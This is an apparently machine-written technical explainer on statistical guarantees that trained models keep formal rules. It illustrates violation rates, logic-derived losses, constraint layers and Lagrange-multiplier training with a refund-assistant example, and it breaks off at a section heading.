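# Probabilistic guarantees on rule violations in models trained with penalties

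## What a bound on rule violations says

A probabilistic guarantee on rule violations states, with a specified level of confidence, that a trained model will break a given rule on no more than a certain share of its future inputs. Usually the model is a neural network that its developers want to perform a task well while following a written rule. Training adjusts the network to lower a number called the loss, and a common way to teach the rule is to add a term to the loss that grows when the network breaks it. Developers can fix the weight on that term by hand, or let it rise and fall during training with the size of the violation, in which case it is a Lagrange multiplier. They can also use proximal updates, which are training steps with a penalty for moving far from the current model. Using these methods does not settle whether they produce a number that someone could rely on after deployment,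 which depends largely on what the number means.

### Two rules for a refund assistant

Suppose an online shop runs an assistant that reads refund requests, looks up orders, replies to customers and can pay out money. The shop has two rules for it.

- Rule A: a refund above $500 needs approval before payment.
- Rule B: the assistant must offer a distressed customer a human agent.

Rule A is easy to state in a formal language: for every payment in the log, if the amount exceeds 500 dollars, the log contains an approval for that payment with an earlier time stamp. Amount, approval and time are fields in the record, so a short program can check whether the assistant broke the rule. Rule B has the same if-then form, and an offer of a human agent is easy to find in a transcript, but no field records whether a customer was distressed.

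A rule written in this way is a specification, meaning that once its terms have values, any input and output together either keep it or break it. Requirements are rarely already written in this form. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for machines with learned components, describes a "specification bottleneck", in which safety requirements are scattered across regulations, procedures, incident reports and unstated expectations. Even Rule A has a loophole, because an assistant that splits a $900 refund into two payments of $450 keeps the rule as written. Under a bound on violations, that split counts as compliance.

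### The violation rate

Write x for an input (the request plus the order record), f(x) for the assistant's output, and D for the distribution of inputs, meaning the population of requests that the guarantee is supposed to cover. The violation indicator I(x, f(x)) equals 1 if the output breaks the rule and 0 if it keeps it. The violation rate V is the probability that the indicator equals 1 on an input from D:

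V = P[ I(x, f(x)) = 1 ], with x drawn from D.

If the assistant composes its replies with some randomness, the probability runs over that randomness too.

Rule A applies only to refunds above $500, so every small refund counts as a case where the assistant kept the rule. If 2 requests in 100 lead to a large refund and the assistant pays half of those without approval, V is only 1%, even though half of the large refunds go out unapproved. The shop may prefer to limit the conditional rate, which is the share of large refunds paid without approval, and the mathematics allows this. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) sets a limit of this kind on the rate of hallucinations (H = 1) among accepted answers (A = 1). As long as some answers are accepted, the condition P(H = 1 | A = 1) ≤ ε is the same as E[HA] ≤ ε E[A]. For the refund assistant,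 where 2% of requests lead to large refunds, a 5% limit on the conditional rate is the same as a 0.1% limit on V.

Accuracy is a poor proxy for V. *Beyond Accuracy* (Delplanque, Genevès and Layaïda, 2026) compares models that fill in missing kinship facts in a family database. CompGCN, a neural model, ranked correct answers higher than UniKER, which combines learned representations with logical rules (0.912 against 0.874 on a score whose maximum is 1). But in one run, CompGCN's predictions contradicted the rule that the brother of a person's sister is also that person's brother in 1,160 of 4,626 checkable instances, compared with 35 of 3,158 for UniKER. CompGCN did better on a rule about aunts, with 6 contradictions in 662 instances against UniKER's 27 in 1,013. A low violation rate on one rule is therefore weak evidence about the rate on another, so a guarantee must specify which rule it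 covers.

### Two probabilities in one sentence

Take the sentence "with 95% confidence, V is at most 1%". The 1% is about future inputs: of the requests that will arrive from D, the assistant breaks the rule on at most one in a hundred, on average. The 95% is about the data behind the claim. The shop had some finite set S of examples, another month would have given it a different set, and a different set could have led to a different model or a different estimate. Written out, with f_S for the model that comes out of the procedure when the data are S, the claim is

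P[ V(f_S) ≤ 0.01 ] ≥ 0.95, with S drawn at random.

V is itself a probability, so one probability sits inside another.

Once the shop has its data and its model, V is a fixed but unknown number. The 95% confidence level, usually written as 1 − δ, describes the procedure. If a thousand shops followed it, each with its own independent data, about 950 or more should end up with a V of at most 1%. For the other shops, the guarantee puts no limit on V, which could be 1.2% or 30%.

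An assistant that handles 10,000 requests a day with V at exactly 1% breaks the rule about 100 times a day, and the guarantee still holds. Raising the confidence to 99.9% does not reduce the number of violations. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, describes "two nested probability layers" and identifies the inner one as the problem for safety-critical uses, because it cannot exclude rare, severe violations.

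The layers are easy to confuse, partly because of the wording in the literature. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) proposes algorithms that satisfy Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, where D is here the data, a(D) is the model that the algorithm a returns, and g measures undesirable behaviour. The paper describes δ as a limit on the probability of undesirable behaviour. This probability is over datasets, so δ limits how often the algorithm returns an unacceptable model, not how often a model misbehaves. In the paper's test on records of 43,303 students, the guarantee was that with roughly 95% probability the mean errors in predicted grades for men and women would differ by no more than 0.05. That guarantee bounds a difference of means rather than a violation rate. The notation also differs in the older literature on optimisation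 under uncertainty. *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019), for example, uses δ for the uncertain input itself and β for the probability that the bound fails.

Bounding an event's probability at a chosen confidence level is routine if the event was fixed before anyone looked at the data. Garatti and Campi (2026) recall the textbook result in *Learning by Compression*: for large N, the upper bound is the observed frequency plus a margin proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of examples. At 95% confidence the margin is about 0.82/√N, or 0.8 percentage points for 10,000 examples, so fifteen violations in 10,000 checked outputs would support a bound of about 1%. (Tighter margins are possible for rare events.) But a trained model is not fixed in advance, as Garatti and Campi explain. The event "the model fails" depends on the model, which depends on the same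 data that would be used to measure its failures. An assistant that had memorised the right action for each of its 10,000 training requests would show no violations on them, however often it broke the rule on new requests.

### Average, chance and pointwise constraints

The limit inside the bracket can take several forms. Let ℓ(x, f(x)) be the violation term, the part of the training loss that increases as the assistant breaks the rule.

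An average constraint limits the mean of ℓ, E[ℓ(x, f(x))] ≤ c. A chance constraint limits the violation rate, V ≤ ε. *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) gives 1% and 5% as typical values of ε. A pointwise constraint requires ℓ(x, f(x)) ≤ c on every input except a set of probability zero. If c is the boundary between keeping and breaking the rule, the pointwise constraint is equivalent to V = 0.

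An example with ten outputs shows how much these constraints differ. For Rule A, let ℓ be the amount the assistant paid without approval, minus $500, so that ℓ above zero means a violation. Suppose the assistant pays nine customers $200 each and one customer $3,000, all without approval. The nine small refunds contribute −300 each and the large one contributes +2,500. The total is −200 and the mean is −20, so an average constraint with a limit of zero holds despite the unapproved $3,000 refund. One output in ten breaks the rule, so a chance constraint at 5% fails, as does the pointwise constraint.

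Counting every negative value of ℓ as zero stops small refunds from offsetting large ones. The mean for the same ten outputs is then $250, so a limit of zero would catch the violation. A limit of zero on this clipped mean is equivalent to the pointwise constraint, which training seldom satisfies exactly. Any positive limit can still allow many small violations. If the limit is $50 and the assistant pays ten refunds of $540 without approval, the clipped mean is $40, which is within the limit even though every output breaks the rule.

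Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the first of these effects "safety compensation", because safe responses offset unsafe ones. They observed it in one of the language models they started from, whose average harm score was already under the limit although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training against the average limit did not make it safer. ("Unsafe" here means a positive score from a learned cost model, so the count depends on that model's accuracy.) Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Everywhere Learning* that averages can hide even more when there are several rules. For example, the assistant might comfortably keep Rule A on chat and break it slightly on email, and do the reverse with Rule B. Both averages can then be within their limits even though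 the assistant breaks one of the rules on each channel.

Average constraints are used mostly because they are tractable. *Safe RLHF* (2023), an influential method for training language models under a harm limit, starts from a requirement on all responses but, because this is hard to guarantee, replaces it with a limit on expected cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the method gives no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to satisfy even this limit. No finite dataset can show that a violation has probability zero, so a learning guarantee for a pointwise requirement generally takes the form of a chance constraint, which allows violations with a small probability ε that shrinks as the data grow.

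### A price or a limit

The shop can build Rule A into training as a penalty or as a constraint. With a penalty, it minimises the task loss plus a fixed penalty weight times the violation term. With a constraint, it minimises the task loss among models whose violation stays under a stated limit. Even when training works correctly, a penalty favours breaking the rule if doing so lowers the task loss by more than the penalty adds. For example, if an instant $600 refund pleases customers enough to lower the task loss by 0.3, and the penalty for skipping approval adds 0.2, training favours skipping approval.

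Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that this makes fixed penalties the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. A penalty weight sets how violations trade off against the rest of the loss, but the resulting level of violation is only known afterwards. Nobody can infer from a weight of 0.2 that V is at most 1%. They also worry about accountability, because lowering the weight relaxes the requirement but can pass for ordinary tuning, whereas raising a limit from 1% to 3% is plainly visible. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, object on statistical grounds that classical learning theory's guarantees for a penalized loss cover only the combined value, which can be low even when the violation term is high.

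A Lagrange multiplier looks like a penalty weight in the formula, but the limit stays in the problem, and training raises the multiplier when the model exceeds the limit and lowers it when the model is within it. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that penalties suit soft preferences, that constrained problems can be hard to solve, and that a model may satisfy a constraint on its training data and break it on new data.

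### Where a guarantee can fail

Between the shop's wish for V below 1% and an assistant that delivers it, there are four places where the argument can break.

The loss may not match the rule. Training needs a quantity that changes smoothly as the model changes, which the 0/1 indicator does not, so it uses a violation term instead. The ten refunds above show that a model can stay within a limit on this term and still break the rule.

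The optimiser may not find a compliant model, even if one exists. Chamon and Ribeiro note that for neural networks it can be difficult to find any parameters that satisfy the constraints, let alone the best ones. Ramirez and colleagues add that training with multipliers can oscillate or diverge. A theorem about the solution of the constrained problem therefore does not necessarily apply to the model that training produces.

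The confidence level accounts for the possibility of an unlucky sample. The shop's data might, for example, contain hardly any large refunds by chance. The confidence level does not account for a change in the population. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, list both problems for driving systems: safety-critical cases are often rare in the training data, and the inputs in operation may drift away from that data. If the shop starts selling furniture and large refunds become five times as common, V still refers to the old distribution.

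Lastly, the rule's terms may not be grounded, meaning that nobody can read their true values from the data or check them against labels. Rule B has this problem, and more data of the same kind will not fix it. A checker that searched the shop's records for "distressed" would never find it, so it would treat the rule as never applying and report a violation rate of zero. Salay and Czarnecki argue that rules can only partly specify human categories such as "pedestrian", so examples have to supply the rest, but they also warn that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) still gives the lack of specifications for learned modules as the reason that the safety of systems containing them is hard to analyse.

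A common workaround is to have a second neural network supply the missing term. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) ranks safety specifications from 0 (no specification) to 7 (everything that humans might want). This approach is level 4, a logical specification that uses learned components to connect human concepts to the world. For the shop, the second network would be a classifier that labels each message "distressed" or "not distressed". Every term in Rule B then has a value, so one can compute V. But V is then the violation rate according to the classifier's labels. If the classifier labels customers as distressed only when they write in capitals, the assistant can reach a V of zero without ever offering a human agent to distressed customers who don't.

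## Turning the rule into something a model can be trained on

Training changes a network's parameters in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. The violation indicator provides no such direction. If the assistant pays $900 without approval, the indicator is 1, and it is still 1 if a small change to the parameters lowers the payment to $890. Its slope is zero everywhere except at $500, where the indicator jumps and the slope is undefined. Several methods derive a smoother violation term from a logical formula, but they give different numbers for the same output, and only some of them support a conclusion about V.

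### Three ways to translate a formula

Rule A has the form "if L then A", where L is "the refund exceeds $500" and A is "the assistant gets approval before paying". The assistant breaks the rule only when L is true and A is false.

Fuzzy logic gives each statement a truth value between 0 and 1 and replaces the logical connectives with arithmetic. "Not a" becomes 1 − a. For "a and b" there are three common choices:

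- Product: ab
- Gödel: min(a, b)
- Łukasiewicz: max(0, a + b − 1)

Suppose the network gives L the value 0.6 and A the value 0.5. The degree to which the output breaks Rule A is the value of "L and not A", which is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.1 depending on the operator.

The choice of operator also affects how well training works. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, compared the operators on a task where a network must learn to read handwritten digits from pairs of images labelled only with the digits' sum. Digit accuracy was 91.7% with the product operator, 87.5% with Łukasiewicz and 82.9% with Gödel. They attribute the Gödel result to that operator's use of the minimum, which passes a training signal only to the smallest value.

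Semantic loss, which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2018, treats the network's outputs as probabilities of independent events. The loss is −log P(the rule holds), where P is the total probability of every combination of true and false that satisfies the rule. Three of the four combinations satisfy Rule A, with a total probability of 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, so the loss is 0.36. Takemura and Inoue group semantic loss with the fuzzy operators, and on Rule A the product operator also gives 0.7. The two differ when a statement appears twice in a formula. "L or not L" is certain to hold, but the product operators give it a value of only 0.75 when L is at 0.5. Calculating the exact probability takes a lot of computation, because the number of combinations doubles with each added statement. For this reason, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) could use semantic loss in only one of the four test tasks in *Learning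 with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*.

Distance-based losses measure how far a quantity is from compliance. For a requirement v ≤ c, the loss is max(v − c, 0). For "and" one takes the larger of the two losses, and for "or" the smaller. (DL2, a method from 2019, uses the sum and the product instead.)

### Rule A under two losses

Suppose the assistant has settled on an amount m and will ask for approval with probability a. The semantic loss is then −ln a for any refund above $500 and zero for the rest. A distance-based loss for "m is at most 500, or the assistant gets approval" is

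min( max(m − 500, 0)/500, 1 − a ),

where dividing by 500 puts dollars on roughly the same scale as probabilities. Here are two refunds under both losses:

| Refund | a | Chance of breaking Rule A | Semantic loss | Distance-based loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $510 | 0.05 | 95% | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| $3,000 | 0.60 | 40% | 0.51 | 0.40 |

The $510 refund is about six times worse under the semantic loss, but the $3,000 refund is twenty times worse under the distance-based loss. The semantic loss depends on how likely a violation is, which V measures, whereas the distance-based loss also depends on how large the violation is. The distance-based ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Dividing by 5 instead of 500 would reverse it, giving losses of 0.95 for the $510 refund and 0.40 for the $3,000 refund.

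The two losses also push training in different directions. For the $510 refund, the distance in dollars is the smaller one, so the distance-based loss pushes the amount down to $500 and does nothing about the skipped approval. The semantic loss has zero gradient with respect to the amount, so it can only make the assistant more likely to ask for approval.

### From a small loss to a small violation rate

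Suppose the violation term ℓ is never negative and is at least t whenever the output breaks the rule. Then ℓ is at least t times the violation indicator on every input. Taking averages over D gives E[ℓ] ≥ tV, or

V ≤ E[ℓ] / t.

This is Markov's inequality. If the mean loss is 0.02 and t = 0.5, then V is at most 4%.

Whether a loss has such a floor t depends partly on how the assistant turns its numbers into actions. Suppose it acts as if a statement is true when the value is above one half. Breaking Rule A then requires a value l of at least 0.5 for L and a value a of at most 0.5 for A. That is enough to work out the floors:

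| Violation term for Rule A | Floor t | Bound on V at a mean of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel: min(l, 1 − a) | 0.5 | 4% |
| Semantic loss: −ln(1 − l(1 − a)) | 0.29 | 7% |
| Product: l(1 − a) | 0.25 | 8% |
| Łukasiewicz: max(0, l − a) | none | none |
| Unapproved dollars above 500 | none | none |

The Gödel floor stays at one half however long the rule is, because taking minimums, maximums and complements never raises a false formula's value above one half. The product and semantic floors shrink as rules get longer. If a rule forbids one combination of ten yes/no statements, the assistant can choose that combination while giving it a probability of only about 1 in 1,000. The semantic loss is then about 0.001, so a mean loss of 0.02 puts no bound on V. Although the Gödel operator has the highest floor, it trained worst in Takemura and Inoue's comparison.

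Semantic loss gives a better bound if the assistant samples each action independently, with exactly the probabilities the network outputs. The chance of a violation on any input is then 1 − e^(−loss), which is never more than the loss, so a mean loss of 0.02 gives V ≤ 2%.

Without a floor on the loss from each violation, a small mean loss does not bound the violation rate. The ten unapproved $540 refunds all broke the rule, but each exceeded the limit by only $40. The shop can create a floor by using a lower limit in the loss than in the rule. If the loss counts unapproved dollars above $450, every violation has a loss of at least $50, so a mean loss of $2 gives V ≤ 4%. But training then also discourages unapproved refunds between $450 and $500, which the rule allows.

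All these bounds use the true mean over D. The average on the training examples can be much lower, as with the assistant that memorised its training requests.

### A loss with a machine-checked proof

Coding these translations by hand introduces further errors. Chevallier and Whyte (2022), in *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving*, examined the code of an earlier system for teaching movements to robots. They found that its definition of "not equal" differed from the published one, and that the code left out the published loss for "until". In their own version, they defined the loss in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and generated the training code from that definition.

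Their rules concern paths, such as "always stay outside this circle". To make the loss smooth, they replace the maximum of a and b with

max_γ(a, b) = γ log( e^(a/γ) + e^(b/γ) ),

which approaches the ordinary maximum as γ shrinks to zero. Their main theorem is that, for any rule in their language and any finite path, the loss tends to zero as γ does if and only if the path keeps the rule. They also proved that the derivative used in training is the right one. Neither result implies that training will find a path that keeps the rule.

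In Chevallier and Whyte's experiments, a low logical loss did not always mean that the path satisfied its rule. They trained a network to imitate a demonstrated path of 100 points, with and without the logical loss, at γ = 0.005. For the rule that the path must stay outside a circle, training with the logical loss reduced it from 0.0789 to 0.0239, and the path stayed outside. Another rule required the path to stay below a line until it was far enough to the right. There the loss fell from 0.0970 to 0.0207, lower than for the circle rule, but the path still crossed the line slightly early.

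Chevallier and Whyte warn against comparing losses across rules, and the smoothing shows why. By their formulas, even a path well clear of the circle at all 100 points has a loss of 0.005 × ln 101, or about 0.023, which is nearly all of the 0.0239. Comparisons within a single rule aren't much easier. With a compound rule, the loss was 0.0291 for a path that briefly entered the forbidden circle and 0.0269 after they quadrupled the penalty weight, which kept the path out. These losses are so close that a developer could hardly tell from them which path complied.

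The logical loss also made the imitation worse, raising the error in the circle test from 0.0047 to 0.0146. Training took up to a few hours on the more complicated rules because the generated code cannot run on a graphics processor.

### Keeping a rule by never triggering it

An assistant that never pays more than $500 follows Rule A on every request, because an if–then rule holds whenever its "if" part is false. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. V is zero and any bound on it is correct, but customers with a valid claim for $900 get nothing.

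Li and colleagues found that losses derived from logic encourage networks to satisfy an if-then rule by making its condition false. They took a standard set of handwritten digits, removed the labels from the sixes, and supplied a rule instead, that an image is a six if it looks like a nine when rotated by 180 degrees. A network trained with DL2 kept the rule on 91.3% of the test sixes but recognised none of them as sixes. A network trained with semantic loss kept it on 97.0% and also recognised none. Both networks had learned not to classify the rotated images as nines, which satisfies the rule without learning to recognise a six.

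The remedy that Li and colleagues propose is to learn how each rule should be satisfied. For "S₁ or S₂", where S₁ and S₂ are the distance-based losses of the two parts, they use the weighted average

τ₁S₁ + τ₂S₂, with τ₁ + τ₂ = 1,

and adjust the weights during training to make it as small as possible. For "and", they adjust the weights to make it as large as possible. Once the weights have converged, these averages equal the ordinary minimum and maximum. Before that, both parts of the rule receive a training signal, so the network is less likely to settle on whichever part was easier at the start. Li and colleagues call the weights "dual variables", but they are not the multipliers that weigh a rule against the task. They only balance the parts of one rule against each other.

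They also prove that if one rule implies another, the first rule's loss is always at least as large as the second's. This makes a falling loss a more meaningful sign of progress, but the loss is still based on distance and has no minimum positive value for a violation, so its size doesn't bound V.

With this method, the network recognised 97.7% of the unlabelled sixes and satisfied the rule on 98.9% of them. Results on other tasks were more modest. When a network predicted shortest distances between points in a graph, its predictions satisfied the basic laws of distance, within some tolerance, 69.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for DL2 and 43.9% without any logical loss.

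The remedy's reliability is also unclear. Takemura and Inoue repeated the digit experiment in their own setup, training on 10,000 examples for five passes and averaging ten runs. Li and colleagues' method recognised none of the sixes. Takemura and Inoue's own method, which encodes the rules as a matrix, recognised 92.3%, and an older system called DeepStochLog recognised 97.7%. When they hid the nines instead, their method's figure fell to 65.6%. They attribute their method's success to the one-to-one match between network outputs and logical statements, but acknowledge that NeurASP, which has the same property, also recognised no sixes. The different training setup may explain the failed replication, but a developer who adopts the remedy should still check that it has worked.

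For the shop, that means reporting both V and the number of large refunds paid. The conditional rate doesn't help here because its denominator is zero when the assistant pays no large refunds.

### Building the rule into the output

The other option is to make violations impossible, or nearly so, by changing how the network produces its output. For Rule A, the shop could have the payment system reject any refund above $500 that has no approval on record. If every payment goes through that system and the records are right, V is zero, so the shop doesn't need a confidence level.

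Researchers have built more general versions of this gate. Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction*, add a final layer, called PAL, to a network that predicts a probability distribution q over outputs y. The layer removes all probability from outputs that break the rule and rescales the rest:

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · 1{y keeps the rule} / Z(x),

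where 1{…} is 1 if y keeps the rule and 0 otherwise, and Z(x) is the total probability that q gives to compliant outputs. The rule can be any combination, using "and", "or" and "not", of linear inequalities in the outputs. This covers Rule A and also maps with many obstacles.

Computing Z(x) exactly takes the most computation, and in general it becomes intractable as the number of outputs grows. Kurscheidt and colleagues reduce the computation by building q from polynomials, so they can do the hard integration once, before training, and reuse the result for every input. The largest case in their map experiments took 17 seconds on one graphics processor, but it had only two coordinates as outputs.

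They tested the layer on predicting where pedestrians, cyclists and cars on a university campus would go next, given areas that nobody can enter. PAL put 0% of its probability in the forbidden areas. Networks that predicted a mixture of bell curves and were trained without the rule put about 14% to 21% there. DeepSeaProbLog, which trains its network to make compliance likely, put 36% to 49% there before invalid samples were filtered out. It was at a disadvantage because it used only a single bell curve, but the result shows that a model trained with a loss term for the rule can comply less than one trained without it. PAL also predicted the actual positions better than either alternative.

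PAL can't handle curved constraints, such as the equations of motion of a vehicle. Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, instead correct the network's output repeatedly until it nearly complies. Each correction is

y_new = y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹ r(y),

where r(y) lists how far y is from satisfying each constraint, J holds the slopes of the constraints, I is the identity matrix, and the damping ε limits the size of the step. Goertzen and colleagues prove that the total squared violation shrinks by at least a constant factor with every correction if the constraints are smooth enough, ε is large enough, and the slope of the total violation stays large enough relative to the violation that remains. The last condition can fail. At the exact centre of a round obstacle, for example, every direction out is equally good and the slope is zero.

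The test case was a controller that steers a vehicle around an obstacle, with 50 output values, 80 constraints and 500 corrections for every output. Over 100 starting positions, the largest violation of the obstacle constraint was 0.0057, compared with 0.0446 for a network trained only with penalties. For the equations of motion, the largest violation was 0.058, compared with 0.209. These figures measure the size of violations, not their frequency. If the indicator counts any excess as a violation, V could still be close to 100%, so a developer has to choose a tolerance before V is informative.

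Training through hundreds of corrections takes a lot of computing time and memory. In *Only Project Once*, Aebersold, Massoudi and Fuge (2026) use a single correction during training and put more weight on whichever constraints it fails to fix, then allow up to ten corrections when the model is used. (They call this projection-adaptive loss, or PAL, but it is unrelated to the PAL layer above.) On an electricity-grid problem with 576 constraints, training took just under 4 hours, compared with almost 10 for an established method, DC3, and the largest violation was smaller (0.0015 against 0.0053). On an urban-planning problem where several competing methods ran out of memory, 98% of their method's outputs met every constraint within the tolerance. The constraints must still have usable slopes, and each one adds computation to every correction.

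All of these methods need to evaluate the rule on each output, and nobody can do that for Rule B. It depends on whether the customer is distressed, which the network cannot change by adjusting its output. Aebersold and colleagues acknowledge that if the program that evaluates the constraints is inaccurate, outputs will satisfy the wrong constraints. If the shop enforces Rule B through the distress classifier described earlier, and the classifier misses a quarter of the 4% of customers who are distressed, the assistant can break the rule on 1% of requests while the system records no violations. The shop could avoid this by forcing the assistant to offer everyone a human agent, which satisfies Rule B without detecting distress, but it would have to pay for the extra staff.

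## Choosing the weight on the penalty

A violation term leaves open how much the rule should count relative to the task. A fixed penalty weight β and the loss that the model reaches together give a bound on V, but β alone does not.

### What a fixed weight bounds

Write the total loss as

L = E[task loss] + β E[ℓ],

and suppose that the task loss and the violation term ℓ are never negative and that ℓ is at least 1 on every violation. Then E[ℓ] is at least V, so L is at least βV, or

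V ≤ L/β.

With L = 0.4 and β = 20, Markov's inequality with a floor of 1 gives a V of at most 2%. A term with a lower floor, such as the Gödel term with its floor of one half, only needs rescaling. A developer who knows the two parts of L separately can get a tighter bound. If the task loss is 0.3, the penalty contributes the other 0.1, so E[ℓ] is 0.005 and V is at most 0.5%.

The bound depends on the task loss never being negative. Most classification losses meet this condition, but the rewards used to train language models can have either sign. If the task loss can fall as low as −5, the bound becomes (L + 5)/β, which is 27% with the same numbers.

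The bigger limitation, as with the earlier bounds, is that L is the true average over D, not the training average. The assistant that memorised its training requests could have a training loss near zero, but if its true loss is 12, the bound at β = 20 is 60%.

A large weight also gives a bound before training starts, if training finds the model with the lowest total loss. Suppose an assistant that declines every large refund has a task loss of 1.5. It never breaks Rule A, so its total loss is 1.5 at any β. The best model's total loss is therefore at most 1.5, so its V is at most 1.5/β, or 1% at β = 150. But the best model may be the assistant that declines every large refund.

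Karalias and Loukas (2020), in *Erdős Goes Neural*, prove a related theorem in a setting where nobody has to estimate the loss from a sample. Their network reads a graph, which is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and has to choose points that satisfy a rule. For example, every two chosen points must have a line between them, which makes the chosen set a clique. The network outputs a probability of choosing each point, so a program can calculate the following loss, or an upper bound on it, for any single graph:

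loss = E[cost] + β P(the set breaks the rule).

The cost is never negative, and β is larger than the highest possible cost. Under these conditions, the theorem guarantees that, with probability at least t, a set drawn at random from the network's output satisfies the rule and has a cost below loss/(1 − t). To prove this, Karalias and Loukas add β to the cost of every set that breaks the rule. Any set whose penalised cost is below β must then satisfy the rule, and Markov's inequality limits how often the penalised cost is higher.

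That proof works only if loss/(1 − t) is at most β, so t can be at most 1 − loss/β. The theorem omits this limit. With a loss of 2 and β = 20, for example, the proof supports a probability of 90% and no higher, because a network that picks a rule-breaking set of zero cost 10% of the time has a loss of exactly 2. With this correction, the theorem gives the L/β bound for one graph at a time, and the probability is over the random choice of set rather than over inputs.

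In Karalias and Loukas's tests on cliques, their method never broke the rule, whereas two networks trained with other penalised losses broke it on 78.1% and 84.7% of graphs from Twitter. They attribute this to their procedure for extracting a set, which adds points one at a time and can reject any point that would break the rule. When they fed random probabilities into the same procedure, it still produced cliques, but these averaged 51% of the best possible size, compared with 82% for the trained network. Training therefore made the cliques larger, while the extraction procedure ensured compliance, much as the payment gate does for Rule A.

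### Letting training set the weight

A multiplier λ replaces the fixed weight with one that responds to the violation. Let f(θ) be the task loss of a model with parameters θ, g(θ) its mean violation, and c the limit. The Lagrangian is

f(θ) + λ( g(θ) − c ).

Dual ascent starts with λ = 0 and repeats two steps:

1. Hold λ fixed and find the θ that minimises the Lagrangian.
2. Add η( g(θ) − c ) to λ, where η is a step size, and replace λ with zero if the result is negative.

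For example, take a model with a single parameter, and minimise (θ − 1)² subject to θ ≤ 0.5. Without the limit, the best value is θ = 1. For a given λ, the Lagrangian is lowest at θ = 1 − λ/2, so the right multiplier is 1, which gives θ = 0.5. Dual ascent gives these values at two different step sizes:

| Updates so far | λ at η = 1 | θ at η = 1 | λ at η = 5 | θ at η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
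| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.5 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.563 | 2.5 | −0.25 |

At a step size of 1, the multiplier approaches 1 and the model approaches the limit from above, so every intermediate model still slightly violates it. At a step size of 5, the multiplier cycles between 0 and 2.5 forever. In this example, the multiplier converges for any step size below 4, and a step size of 2 gets it to the answer in a single update. However, those numbers depend on the shape of f and g, which nobody knows in advance for a neural network.

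Followed literally, the first step requires retraining the network after every change in λ. In *Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning*, Fioretto, Tran and colleagues (2020) instead train for one pass through the data, update the multipliers, and continue with the same network. Ramirez and colleagues update the multiplier at every training step, which added about 5% to the running time in one of their tests and under 2% in another. In both versions, the network has only partly adjusted to a multiplier before it changes, which is another reason the two can keep changing in response to each other without settling.

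### Which model the guarantee covers

In the cycle above, training alternates between two models, one that exceeds the limit by 0.5 and one that is 0.75 below it. The developer gets one or the other depending on whether training stops after an even or an odd number of updates. On average, though, the two models are 0.125 below the limit.

This is true more generally. Each update adds η times the excess to λ, and replacing negative values with zero can only raise λ. After T updates from λ = 0, the multiplier is therefore at least η times the sum of all the excesses so far, which means that

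average excess ≤ λ/(ηT).

If the multiplier stays below some ceiling, the right-hand side shrinks to zero as training goes on, however much the individual models fluctuate. The argument does not cover the last model, which is usually the one that gets deployed. Many guarantees for multipliers therefore apply to an average of the models from different stages of training, or to a mixture that picks one of those models at random for each request.

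Averaging the parameters works in this example, giving θ = 0.375, but it is risky with neural networks because the average of two good networks can be a bad one. A mixture avoids this problem. If one refund assistant has a V of 4% and another has a V of 0%, choosing between them by coin toss for every request gives a V of 2%. The shop has to toss again for each request, because a single toss would leave an even chance of running the 4% assistant permanently. But a mixture can perform worse on the task than a single model. In the θ example, an equal mixture has an average task loss of 0.78, compared with 0.25 for the single model at θ = 0.5.

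*Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) uses a mixture to handle constraints with no usable slope, including limits on V itself. It treats training as a game between the model and the multipliers. The model trains on the task loss plus a smooth substitute for the violation, while the original constraint determines how the multipliers change. For Rule A, the assistant could train on the semantic loss while λ rises or falls with the share of requests on which a program finds an unapproved large refund. With the ten unapproved refunds of $540, a distance-based loss is small, but the program counts ten violations out of ten, so λ rises quickly.

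Because the model and the multipliers respond to different quantities, the usual analysis of the Lagrangian no longer applies. Cotter and colleagues replace it with two conditions. The sequence of models must do nearly as well on the smooth substitute as the best single model in hindsight. The multipliers must meet a stricter condition, low swap regret, which means that no policy of replacing every use of one setting with another would have done much better. The result is a mixture, which they prove never needs more than m + 1 models for m constraints. With one rule, the shop would have to store at most two assistants. In the one-parameter example, a mixture that uses θ = 1 for 60% of requests and θ = −0.25 for the rest meets the limit exactly.

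The violations used to update the multiplier still come from the training data. For the assistant that memorised its training requests, the count is zero, so λ falls to zero and stays there. A second paper with Cotter as first author, *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018), fits the model on the training set and the multipliers on a separate validation set, where memorising the training examples doesn't help. The paper describes using separate datasets as a heuristic that seems to work well. Because training also uses the validation set at every update, the violation rate on that set becomes less reliable evidence about new requests.

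### When a fixed penalty gives the exact answer

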